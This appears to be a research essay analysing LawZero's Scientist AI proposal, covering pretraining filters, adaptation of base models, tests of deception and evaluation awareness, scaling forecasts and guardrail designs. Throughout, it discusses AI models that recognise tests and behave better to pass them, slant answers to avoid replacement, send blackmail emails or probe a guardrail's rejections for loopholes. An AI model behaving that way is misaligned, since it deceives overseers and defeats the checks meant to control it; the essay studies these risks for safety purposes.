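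Existing deception tests may not work at every point on the curve. Many put a chat assistant in charge of email or a server, but a base model often cannot use tools, and a Predictor only returns a probability. A model may stop sending blackmail emails only because it no longer sends any emails. A better measure for a Predictor would be how far its answers move away from the evidence when an honest answer would have an unwelcome result. The team could ask the base model the same questions in a format it can handle, although a completely fair comparison would be hard.

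Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems now know when people are testing them and change their behaviour to pass. Let *d* be the rate of deception when a model doesn't recognise a test, and *s* the share of tests that it does recognise. If it never deceives in a test it recognises, the measured rate is

measured deception = (1 − *s*) × *d*.

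Suppose *d* stays at 20% throughout adaptation while *s* rises from 10% to 90%. Measured deception then falls from 18% to 2%. Bengio hopes to see this sort of curve, but here the model has become no more honest.

Starting from a base model makes this less likely, because its training never rewarded it for passing tests. The form of the Predictor's task also helps, because testers could mix questions whose answers they know into real questions from a working guardrail, leaving few clues about which were which. Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to be stateless, so it cannot remember earlier questions and use them to infer who is asking. But the rarest and most important questions, such as whether an action would help an AI escape, would still be hard to imitate, because testers would have few real examples to copy and an invented question might read like a story.

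A plateau in the curve, like the one in Kutasov and colleagues' small alignment run, would suggest that adaptation was missing part of the problem. A steady decline would be more encouraging, but it would not provide the kind of assurance expected from the theorem. If deception started at 20% after a billion tokens of adaptation and halved each time the number of tokens doubled, the team would need 200 trillion tokens to reach one in a million, more than 13 times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter run from scratch.

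The curve would be most useful for deciding whether an adapted model is good enough for a particular job. Without one, a company choosing a guardrail today would probably use an ordinary language model, which may deceive as often as the adapted model did before adaptation. If the adapted model deceives a tenth as often on realistic questions, and keeps that advantage after attempts to undo its training, the company has a good reason to switch. A low rate in tests would be much weaker evidence for a system that might one day have to contain an agent far more capable than itself, because the tests are least likely to include the failures that matter.

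## Filtering the pretraining text

Since adaptation may leave a model's inherited goals in place, a team could try to stop the model from acquiring them. The team would remove, rewrite or label the agentic material in the pretraining text, train a new model on that text by ordinary next-token prediction, and then adapt it. Filtering adds little to the cost, but the new pretraining run would take about US$11 million of computing for the 70-billion-weight model priced earlier, compared with at least US$29 million for a Scientist AI of the same size.

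Researchers have so far filtered for narrower things than agency, such as dangerous biology, harmful web pages and writing about AI.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that would know little about biological weapons even after anyone could download and modify them. They first defined that knowledge using a public set of exam questions whose answers are harmless but stand in for dangerous information.

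A language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. A simple word search showed that about 92% of the pretraining text contained too few of these keywords to need a closer look. The strictest version of the filter deleted the rest, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them.

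A classifier returns a probability, so the team also has to choose a threshold for deletion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 500 million documents and 1% of them are on the target subject. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which leaves 250,000 target documents in the corpus and deletes 9.9 million harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%, which leaves 50,000 in the corpus and deletes 49.5 million harmless ones. The stricter threshold removes 200,000 more target documents but also deletes nearly 40 million more harmless ones.

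Finally, the team trains one model on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on all of it. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens. When the models judged each exam answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their abilities in unrelated subjects did not measurably fall. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models made safe after pretraining. The filter used less than 1% of the computing. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

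Deleting whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are on the target subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead replaced individual tokens with a placeholder. As a harmless test case, they filtered out medicine while trying to preserve biology. Their classifier had to recognise phrases in context to flag all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

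In the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens worked far better than deleting documents. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. It scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger training runs.

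### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well on behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained a model with 1.7 billion weights only on the safest category. They gave this model and one trained on unfiltered text the same chat and safety training, then a little unrelated fine-tuning. The filtered model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered model. The researchers think the filtered model had not learned how to respond to harmful text because it had never seen any.

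Adding text worked better. Rewriting moderately harmful pages to explain their dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for toxic language. Adding toxic text to pretraining made the model more toxic at first but made later detoxification more effective. After detoxification, a model pretrained with 10% toxic data was less toxic than one pretrained on clean data.

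O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training text, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. For example, a model cannot produce a laboratory protocol it has never read, but it can produce rude text without having read any particular document, because it can combine ordinary words and what it learned from ordinary quarrels.

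Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, but did not train one of them to predict the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the text. On moral dilemmas that an AI might face, the filtered and unfiltered models both put learning and creativity first among their values. For a third model, they inserted short first-person reflections by an assistant with a written set of principles into about a tenth of the documents from the start of training. This model put truthfulness and justice first, although the reflections added only 0.55% to the text.

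A disposition can also survive in text that looks harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic records of AI agents at work. Even when the researchers deleted the harmful actions before training, the models were unusually misaligned. Models trained on records that were harmless from the start were less misaligned. The researchers concluded that the disposition came from the model that generated the records and was present throughout its writing. They cite Draganov and colleagues, who found that a model prompted to have a trait can pass it on to models from other families, even through filtered text. This finding weakens the earlier reassurance that a labelling model could not pass hidden traits to a Predictor with unrelated starting weights.

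### Removing text about AI

One filter did change a disposition, in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that models learn how to behave as AIs from what people write about AIs, so they deleted most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data. They asked models with 6.9 billion weights what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations. Each situation had one aligned option and one misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any goal.

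| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 45% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% stories of misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | Not reported |

(Tice and colleagues measured ability after chat training and misaligned choices before it.)

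Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model might have failed to understand many of the questions. But the filtered model was the same size and could evidently tell the options apart, which makes it more likely that the unfiltered model had learned conflicting ideas of what an AI would do. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it on single multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave as agents.

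This filter probably worked because it removed a topic. Discussion of AI, like virology, has recognisable words and boundaries. The filtered model had still read about many scheming humans, but about few AIs that behaved like them. A team could probably remove agents' logs and stories about rogue computers in the same way, while keeping text about human ambition in general.

Adding good examples helped far more than deleting bad ones, but it is a poor fit for Scientist AI. Training on millions of stories about trustworthy AIs may make an assistant more trustworthy, but it may simply lead a guardrail to expect AIs to be trustworthy and underestimate the chance that another company's agent will do harm. The Predictor needs to model AI behavior accurately, which is also a reason to keep the existing discussion of AI failures.

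The results of these experiments differ on how early such text has to appear. After chat training, Tice and colleagues' model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. By this measure, a team could get nearly all the benefit by continuing to train an existing model instead of starting a new run.

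Minder and colleagues found almost the opposite. Reflections added only near the end of pretraining made their model harder to trick into harmful answers but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. In models with 1.7 billion weights, starting early improved those choices by about 4 percentage points compared with starting late. In the 3-billion-weight models, which were also trained on five times as much text, the gap was 19 points. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) may explain this. It found that a network's internal representations of character traits form early in pretraining and that later training refines them without erasing them.

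Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Many of Tice and colleagues' added documents described situations close to those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas their training had never targeted. If so, late training may be enough to teach a model the right answers to familiar questions but not to change its values more broadly. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that adaptation should not be judged only by small models or familiar tests.

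### What a strict agency filter would delete

A filter meant to go further and remove agency itself would delete every passage in which someone wants something, plans how to get it, or tries to persuade someone else.

A history book might explain that Napoleon gathered more than 400,000 men in 1812 because he wanted to force Russia back into his blockade of British trade, and that the retreating Russians burned their stores so that the French could not use them. The filter would keep the statements that the army gathered and the stores burned, but delete the reasons for both. A network trained on the remaining text could learn that invasions and fires go together without learning why.

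The filter would remove most of *Pride and Prejudice*, including the opening sentence about a rich bachelor's supposed need for a wife, Mrs Bennet's efforts to make her husband call on Mr Bingley, both of Mr Darcy's proposals and the letter in which he defends himself. It would leave some mentions of incomes and weather, and the distances between houses.

The filter would remove useful information even from a lab notebook. A chemist might write that a blue sample turned green at 62 °C, that she suspects contamination and plans to repeat the test with a fresh reagent, and that the second sample turned green at 61 °C. The filter would delete the middle entry and keep both temperatures. Readers could then no longer tell that the second test was a check on the first, which is what makes it good evidence.

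Filtering tokens instead of documents would keep more of the surrounding text, but it would still be unclear which tokens to remove. Verbs such as "fled", "hid" and "offered" all imply a goal. Removing them would leave little narrative, but the network can still learn about goals if they stay. Even small traces can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

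A strict filter would also leave much less text. If it deleted two-thirds of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the team would have to train on the remaining 5 trillion tokens three times to keep the run the same length. Tice and colleagues also had to repeat some of their text, but they were replacing less than a tenth of it.

### The human-text dilemma

Critics of Scientist AI argue that the model would be too weak to be useful without human text, but that pretraining on human text would again produce a network that can play malicious characters.

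The first half of the dilemma is convincing. A model trained only on measurements, program outputs and proofs might do well in mathematics, but a guardrail has to predict what people will do with an answer. Such a model could not judge the risk of giving a stranger a poison recipe if it had never read about anyone who wanted to hurt somebody.

LawZero rejects the second half, arguing that contextualization, which labels speech as speech, makes deletion unnecessary. A Predictor has no incentive to write like a schemer if the schemer's words appear only as a record of what someone said and training rewards it for explaining that record. In his talk to AI safety researchers, Bengio therefore proposed keeping all the data that developers use for leading models, including everything people write.

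The experiments give this reply some support. Maini and colleagues got better results from rewriting harmful text than from deleting it. Also inserting a special warning token throughout unsafe passages improved the results further, lowering compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. Compliance was about 30% when they introduced the token only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining.

That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of early labelling. If "standard pretraining" means the raw text that gave a rate of 38.8%, the late token lowered the rate by about 9 points, while the early token lowered it by about 12 points from the 20.0% reached with rewritten text and moral lessons. Most of the gap between 8% and 30% would then come from the rewritten text and moral lessons. This is fairly good news for adaptation, because a team that adds its labels late may lose less than the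 full gap.

Minder and colleagues also found that, in their smaller models, rewriting the assistant's reflections in the third person removed nearly all of their effect on how well the model followed its principles. If a network learns values mainly from text it has to produce in the first person, then rewriting "I must stop them from deleting me" as a report of what a character said should weaken its effect on the network's values.

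The results on AI discussion suggest the opposite. The documents Tice and colleagues added included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters that described AIs from the outside, yet the models' choices still changed. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training on text which mentions bad behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce that behaviour, and offers contextualization as the solution. But a news report about a deceptive AI already describes another system's behaviour, and adding the newspaper's name and the date would not obviously change what a language model learns from it.

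LawZero's better defence is that its Predictor answers a different kind of question. Tice and colleagues asked models to continue a text about an AI assistant, so whatever a model predicted an AI would do became its own choice. A Predictor trained on the same articles would assign a higher probability to the statement that an AI will deceive its developers, but this would be a belief about AIs, and quite possibly a correct one. The protection therefore depends on both the labels and the training objective, and a team that added labels but kept ordinary next-token prediction could not count on it.

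Even with both, the network may learn to imitate. If LawZero uses next-token questions to make training efficient, a Predictor trained on a schemer's email must predict what the schemer would write next, just as a language model does. The label marks the email as someone else's words, but it does not remove the network's ability to produce them. LawZero needs to show that this ability never affects answers in factual syntax.

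Minder and colleagues' work gives a reason to test this carefully. They trained models with a special token that marked the assistant's voice. When they replaced the token with the ordinary word "assistant" during testing, the models' resistance to harmful requests collapsed, although their values barely changed. Factual syntax is also a kind of label, so behaviour that depends on it can fail when the syntax changes.

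LawZero's reply is a good argument against deleting human text, because deletion has major drawbacks and often fails to remove the disposition. But LawZero has not yet shown that labelling is enough to prevent implicit agency.

### What filtering leaves unproved

A training run on filtered text starts from random weights, as the safety theorem requires. The theorem still does not cover it, because the network learns from raw text by next-token prediction, however thoroughly that text is filtered.

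Filtering might make dangerous Predictors rarer among the possible starting points for adaptation, but nobody has measured by how much. Tice and colleagues' filter cut misaligned choices by about a third. That reduction would be useful in a product, but it is far too small to reach the tiny probabilities in Bengio and colleagues' argument.

Choosing a filter by how well the resulting model does in behavioural tests is risky, because the model that does best may only be best at looking harmless. Choosing between saved copies of an adapted model carries the same risk. It would be safer to choose the filter by how accurately it classifies text.

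Filtering could still give adaptation a better starting point, and LawZero could test this without paying for any pretraining, because Tice and colleagues have released a filtered model and a matching unfiltered one. Adapting each on 50 billion contextualized tokens would cost about US$3,600 in computing at the prices used earlier, or US$31,000 with the most expensive way of scoring unobserved statements. If the filtered model became honest after much less adaptation, a filter would be worth adding to the next large pretraining run. If both models needed the same amount, LawZero could save the money and start from an ordinary base model.

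## Smaller and specialised models trained from scratch

A model small enough for a university to train can start from random weights and read only contextualized text, two conditions that adaptation gives up. LawZero wants such models mainly as a proof of concept. A research group might also want one to make predictions in a single scientific field or to check the output of a larger model that nobody fully trusts.

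### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The small-model experiments that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours would pair each Predictor with an open model of the same size, trained on the same data. The paired models can still differ in other ways that affect the result.

Few developers publish their training text, so LawZero would have to choose a model whose developer does, such as one from the OLMo family. Matching a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens would cost about US$290,000 even before the extra statements are added, 14 times as much as the 10-billion-weight run priced earlier. Training an ordinary model on a smaller corpus as the comparison would be cheaper. LawZero could then use the same code and settings for both models, whereas an open model's developer may have spent months tuning its own code and settings.

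The two models should also get comparable amounts of computing. Scoring unobserved statements takes 2.7 to 8.7 times the ordinary computing per record, so training both models on the same records gives the Predictor much more computing. With equal computing, the Predictor may train on only a ninth of the text. Reporting both comparisons would show whether the method gets more out of each record and whether it is worth the extra computing.

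The same problem comes up when the models answer questions. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor answer immediately or average over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Ordinary language models also improve when they can reason before answering. A Predictor that averages over 20 sets of statements should therefore be compared with a language model that uses the same amount of compute to reason.

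The labelling model could give the Predictor another advantage by adding some of its own knowledge to the training text, for example when it replaces "the minister" with a name and adds the date. LawZero could check for this by training another model on the same contextualized text with ordinary next-token prediction. If that model were as honest and capable as the Predictor, the labels would explain the improvement and the new objective would be unnecessary.

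Each version also needs several training runs with different random starting weights. Suppose the measured rate of deception varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between one run of each version then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 6-point improvement could easily be luck. With five runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the same improvement would be convincing.

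### When the problem appears only in larger models

If neither model deceives anyone in 1,000 test questions, the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is safer, because neither model had a tendency to deceive that the method could remove. A weak model can also appear deceptive when it is only confused, as may have happened with the small Qwen models in the peer-protection replication. Testers could check whether the mistakes favour the model, as they should if the cause is self-preservation, or go in both directions, as they should if the model is confused.

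A model's ability to recognise tests may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested ordinary use. They took the average difference as a direction and measured how well it separated new prompts of the two kinds. The Qwen models did not fit the trend, and the researchers left them out, partly because earlier work suggested they had seen benchmark questions in training.

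*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) added Qwen back and tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. It found no sign that Qwen had simply memorised the test. In the table, a separation of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, where guessing would score 50%.

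| Model | Weights | Separation inside the network | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

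The fourth-smallest Qwen model scored lower than all three smaller ones, although a forecast from their scores would have been about 0.8. In Gemma 2, separation fell steadily as the models got larger.

These numbers show that a network contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt. The network may never use that information, so the numbers are not direct evidence about deception. They are still a problem for LawZero's plan. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights contained the information but did no better than chance when asked, so LawZero can't establish that a small model is unaware of a test by asking it. LawZero also can't assume that a trend in one family of models will hold in another.

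### Extrapolating from several sizes

LawZero could train Predictors and ordinary models at, say, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion weights, with 20 tokens per weight, and fit a curve to each kind:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^−α

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *L* is the loss, and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The two kinds of model have different training losses, so *L* would have to be measured on a shared set of true-or-false questions.

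The exponent α matters most. Suppose both kinds of model do equally well at 10 billion weights and have the same *E*, but α is 0.050 for ordinary models and 0.045 for Predictors. The 70-billion-weight run priced earlier uses 525 times as much computing as the 10-billion-weight run. At that scale, a Predictor would need twice the computing of an ordinary model to do equally well. At the scale of Grok 4, it would need 3.3 times as much. A difference of 0.005 would be easy to miss with only four model sizes, so a small Predictor that matches an ordinary model is weak evidence that a large one would.

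The largest of the four models takes about 1,100 times as much computing as the smallest, and the 70-billion run would take 525 times as much as the largest. LawZero could test the fit by using the three smaller models to forecast the result at 10 billion weights, and publishing the forecast before training that model. The 10-billion model takes only eleven times as much computing as the next largest. An accurate forecast would justify paying for another step of similar size, but treating it as a forecast for the full run would be a mistake.

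Behaviour is harder to extrapolate than loss. Suppose a deception works only if 40 answers all mislead in the right direction. A model that manages each answer 80% of the time succeeds in about 0.01% of attempts. At 90% it succeeds in 1.5%, and at 98% in 45%. Testers who counted only successful deceptions would see almost nothing and then a sudden jump. It would be better to measure how far each answer moves from the evidence, in log-odds, because this can rise gradually. But this measure also fails if small models have no tendency to mislead, because zeros in small models are compatible with any later rise.

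Small models can be tested against exact probabilities, which large ones can't. A made-up world with 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, and a computer can check them all. LawZero could invent speakers who make claims about these facts, including a liar whose claims nine others repeat, calculate the exact posterior, and see whether the Predictor's answers in factual syntax follow the evidence or the majority. This would also test the claim in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues that Scientist AI gets safer and more accurate with more computing. If it does, the answers of larger Predictors should be closer to the exact posterior. LawZero accepts that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing, and this would be one of the cheapest ways to do it.

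### Models for a single field

A Predictor for one scientific field could be useful without being as capable as a general model. The 2025 paper also lists narrow knowledge as a way to limit the risk from an AI system, since a system that knows only one subject has less knowledge to use in planning. Whether to train such a model from random weights depends partly on how capable it would be, and past work provides some evidence.

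Biomedical language models are the best-known case in which training from scratch worked better than adapting a general model. BioBERT, from 2019, started from Google's general model BERT and continued training on biomedical text. In 2020, Microsoft researchers trained PubMedBERT, a model of about the same size, from scratch on around 3 billion words of biomedical abstracts. It averaged about 81 on a set of biomedical language tasks, compared with about 80 for BioBERT. The improvement came partly from vocabulary. PubMedBERT's word list was made from medical text, while BioBERT used BERT's list, which split the drug name "naloxone" into four pieces.

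Training from scratch can work with very little compute. *Matching Domain Experts by Training from Scratch on Domain Knowledge* describes a model with 124 million weights that learned from 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text and predicted the results of experiments about as well as human experts. Under the assumptions used earlier, one pass through that text would take less than one GPU hour. However, large general models had already beaten the experts on this task, so the small model did not match the best models available.

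In mathematics, Google's Minerva, an adapted model, scored higher than Meta's Galactica, which was trained from scratch. Both date from 2022. Galactica had 120 billion weights and was trained on about four passes over 106 billion tokens of scientific text. Minerva was a general language model trained further on mathematical text. On a standard set of competition problems, Galactica got 20.4% right and the largest Minerva, with 540 billion weights, got 33.6%. Size does not fully explain the gap, because a Minerva with 62 billion weights got 27.6% with roughly the same total computing as Galactica. The comparison is still imperfect, since Galactica had to cover all of science.

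Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a more recent scientific model trained from scratch. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, so starting from a model pretrained on English would have helped little.

| Model trained from scratch | Weights | Text from the field | Text per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 110 million | 3 billion words | 27 |
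| Neuroscience model | 124 million | 1.3 billion tokens | 10 |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 106 billion tokens | 0.9 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9 trillion nucleotides | 225 |

Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that training from scratch does well when the field has enough text for a model of the size the job needs, and when the job requires little knowledge from outside the field. At 20 tokens per weight, a field with 3 billion tokens can support a model of about 150 million weights, and one with 100 billion tokens can support 5 billion. If the job needs a larger model than the field's text can support, the team has to draw on general text.

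This would explain why companies still find adaptation attractive. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that many institutions could reach frontier performance by continuing to train open models. The company is describing its own method, but the claim is plausible for professional work, which depends on general language and reasoning as well as specialist documents.

Evo 2's training data contain no human writing. They are DNA sequences, which are measurements, so there is no speaker to imitate and almost nothing to contextualize. But Evo 2 estimates how likely a sequence is, much as a language model estimates how likely a wording is, and it can't process questions in English. As a safety measure, its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms such as humans, and it does poorly on them. Turning such a model into a Predictor would require connecting its scores to statements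 that can be true or false.

A field Predictor could judge only part of most safety questions. In LawZero's toxin example, a chemistry model might estimate the 55% chance that the steps work, but not how likely the user is to poison somebody, because that depends on knowledge of people. The safety theorem would not help much with this weakness, because Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which a small model is most likely to make.

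### A large generator with a small checker

One could combine the strengths of both kinds of model by having a large pretrained model propose hypotheses and a small Predictor trained from scratch score them. This resembles the division between Explainer and Predictor. If the team adds the large model only after training the Predictor, the large model does not influence the Predictor's weights.

The generator can still influence the outcome by leaving out hypotheses. Suppose a surprising laboratory result has a 60% chance of being contamination, a 30% chance of being a real effect and a 10% chance of being a faulty instrument, and the generator omits contamination. If the Predictor only compares the hypotheses it receives, the real effect gets 30/40, or 75%. If it instead gives each hypothesis its own probability, the two add up to 40%, and the missing 60% shows that the list is incomplete.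 This protection requires more of the small model, because it is harder to estimate how likely a hypothesis is than to judge which of two is more likely.

The more hypotheses the generator proposes, the more likely it also is that the Predictor will give a false one a high score. If this happens with one false hypothesis in 1,000, a list of ten independent false hypotheses has about a 1% chance of including such an error, and a list of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A team that always accepts the highest-scoring hypothesis would tend to select these errors. Averaging over a random sample, as the Predictor does with the Explainer's statements, is safer than searching for the best score.

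The danger is greater if the generator can learn what gets through. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could use a guardrail's past rejections to find a loophole, much as people find jailbreaks. He called a completely adversarial contest hopeless for the guardrail. His solution is to train both sides together, using the same network to propose and to judge, and to stop the proposing side from optimising where the judging side is uncertain. That network would have to be large, so the savings from using a small checker would be lost. A team with a downloaded generator could at least hide the checker's scores from it, limit the number of proposals and use generators from several unrelated model families.

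How much this design can achieve depends on the kind of hypothesis. A small model can check a mathematical proof with the help of a program that verifies each step, even if it could never have found the proof. It can't check a claim that software has no hidden back door unless it understands the software nearly as well as the author did. A well-calibrated Predictor should then give an uncertain answer, and the team would have to reject the proposal or ask a person. It would be worse if a small Predictor gave a confident wrong answer because it failed to account for the limits of its understanding.

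### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher". The student learns quickly because it is trained on the teacher's probability for every possible answer, not just on the correct answer. The student can start from random weights, but for Scientist AI this provides almost no protection if the teacher is an ordinary language model.

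The problem with distillation is that it measures loss as distance from the teacher. The safety argument requires loss to be distance from the honest posterior, so that an honest Predictor has the lowest loss. If the teacher slants its answers to avoid replacement, a student that copies it perfectly has zero loss, and training penalises an honest student for disagreeing. The teacher's goals are openly present in its answers, so the student can learn them without the hidden signals involved in subliminal learning.

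Contextualization is a safer way to use the teacher. Each answer could go into the training data as a communication act, such as "Model M gave this statement a probability of 0.9." The Predictor would then treat the answer as evidence and estimate separately whether the statement is true. It would learn more slowly than an ordinary student, and it could still rely on the teacher too much. If the teacher is right on 95% of checkable questions but biased on uncheckable questions about its own replacement, the Predictor may apply the same 95% accuracy to those. The Predictor needs some records of such answers turning out to be false.

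A large Scientist AI trained from scratch would be a much better teacher, because it is itself trained to match the posterior. Distillation would make the result cheaper to use, but LawZero would still have to pay for the large run first. A student with 7 billion weights needs about a tenth of the computing per token of a teacher with 70 billion. If the student processed every question and passed the hardest 5% to the teacher, the total would be about 15% of the computing needed to use the teacher for everything. This works only if the student reliably identifies which questions to pass on. LawZero could measure that by sending the teacher a random sample of the questions the student kept, with extra samples from rare and dangerous subjects, where the student has had the least training.

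## Whether a non-agentic design can compete

An honest Scientist AI could still have little effect if contemporary agentic systems were far more capable, because companies would keep using the agents and might have no system capable of checking them. Such a gap could arise because a Scientist AI project may have less compute for pretraining, leaves out most reinforcement learning, and gives its model little practice in acting, and because other developers make progress during the project.

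Adapting an open model largely solves the shortage of pretraining, because the model's developer has already paid for that training, whereas training from scratch solves it only if somebody pays for a frontier run. Neither route by itself makes up for the missing reinforcement learning and practice.

### Pretraining and lost time

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

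Suppose a team adapts an open model that is three months behind the best system, the average lag Epoch estimated in 2025, which may have changed since. The model starts 3.5 points behind. If adaptation and testing take six months and leave its ability unchanged, it is 10.5 points behind on release. If the team then releases an adapted version of a newer open model every six months, the gap grows to 17.5 points just before each release and falls back to 10.5 afterward. The gap stays within this range as long as other companies keep publishing strong models.

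A team that trains from scratch on a fixed budget has no such support. Suppose it can spend US$108 million a year on computing, half of the total that Canada and Germany have offered LawZero. Suppose also that the largest training run in 2025 was the size of Grok 4's and that the largest run grows fourfold each year, close to the rate Epoch measured up to 2024, while a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before.

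| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Fixed-budget run (FLOP) | Ratio | Delay in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 2.5 years |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 3.3 years |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 260 | 4.0 years |

The team falls about nine months further behind every year. Scoring unobserved statements would take 2.7 to 8.7 times the ordinary computing and add another 0.7 to 1.6 years to each delay. The delay in ability should be shorter than the delay in computing, because the team can use published improvements in architecture and data. Its 2028 model would be better than a 2024 model trained with the same computing.

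### What reinforcement learning adds

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. According to the article, most of what models know still comes from pretraining, and the later training refines how they reason with it.

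A team that adapts a base model gives up this progress, and a team that trains from scratch inherits no abilities or goals from an earlier model. A team that starts from a model already trained with reinforcement learning keeps more of the ability, but also any goals that came with it.

Some of the loss may be recoverable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and found that base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. In these models, the training seemed mainly to increase how reliably they found solutions that the base model could already reach. The result may not hold for the much longer reinforcement learning that companies now use.

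If it does hold, a Predictor could pick out the good attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one correct solution in 50 attempts. If the Predictor accepts every correct solution and 2% of the wrong ones, then choosing at random among the accepted solutions gives a correct answer about 70% of the time. This improvement requires 50 times as much computing per question and a Predictor that is very good at spotting mistakes.

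Consequence invariance still allows rewards for matching fixed records, such as the known answers to mathematics problems, but not for practising on a live website. Bengio and colleagues write that training the Predictor on its own interactions and their results would fall outside the setting they analysed and bring back the selection pressure they want to exclude.

### Learning to act from records

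In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that language models a year or two earlier were very knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that making them useful in practice took a lot of extra training. He worried that a Scientist AI would have the same problem.

Bengio replied that developers could train the Predictor on records of what agents did, what they observed and what happened next. The records could come from any agent, or from watching events in which no agent took part. The Predictor would learn from them how likely an action is to achieve a goal in a given situation. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses all its experience to learn how the world works and then uses that knowledge to choose actions.

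A model would probably learn a lot about using software from records of other agents' work. But the records cover only situations those agents got into, and a new system will make different mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any mistake it doesn't correct ruins the task. If it corrects none, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If practice teaches it to correct nine in ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Good records would include some recoveries, but mostly from mistakes that other agents tend to make.

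The Predictor would also depend on agents that others had trained by reinforcement learning, and it could learn little about tasks that no agent had attempted. Developers have to retrain or fine-tune it when new records arrive. Bengio expects to borrow solutions from research on continual learning, which tries to let models absorb new information without a full training run. Ordinary language models need these solutions just as much.

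### Gwern's argument that agents will win

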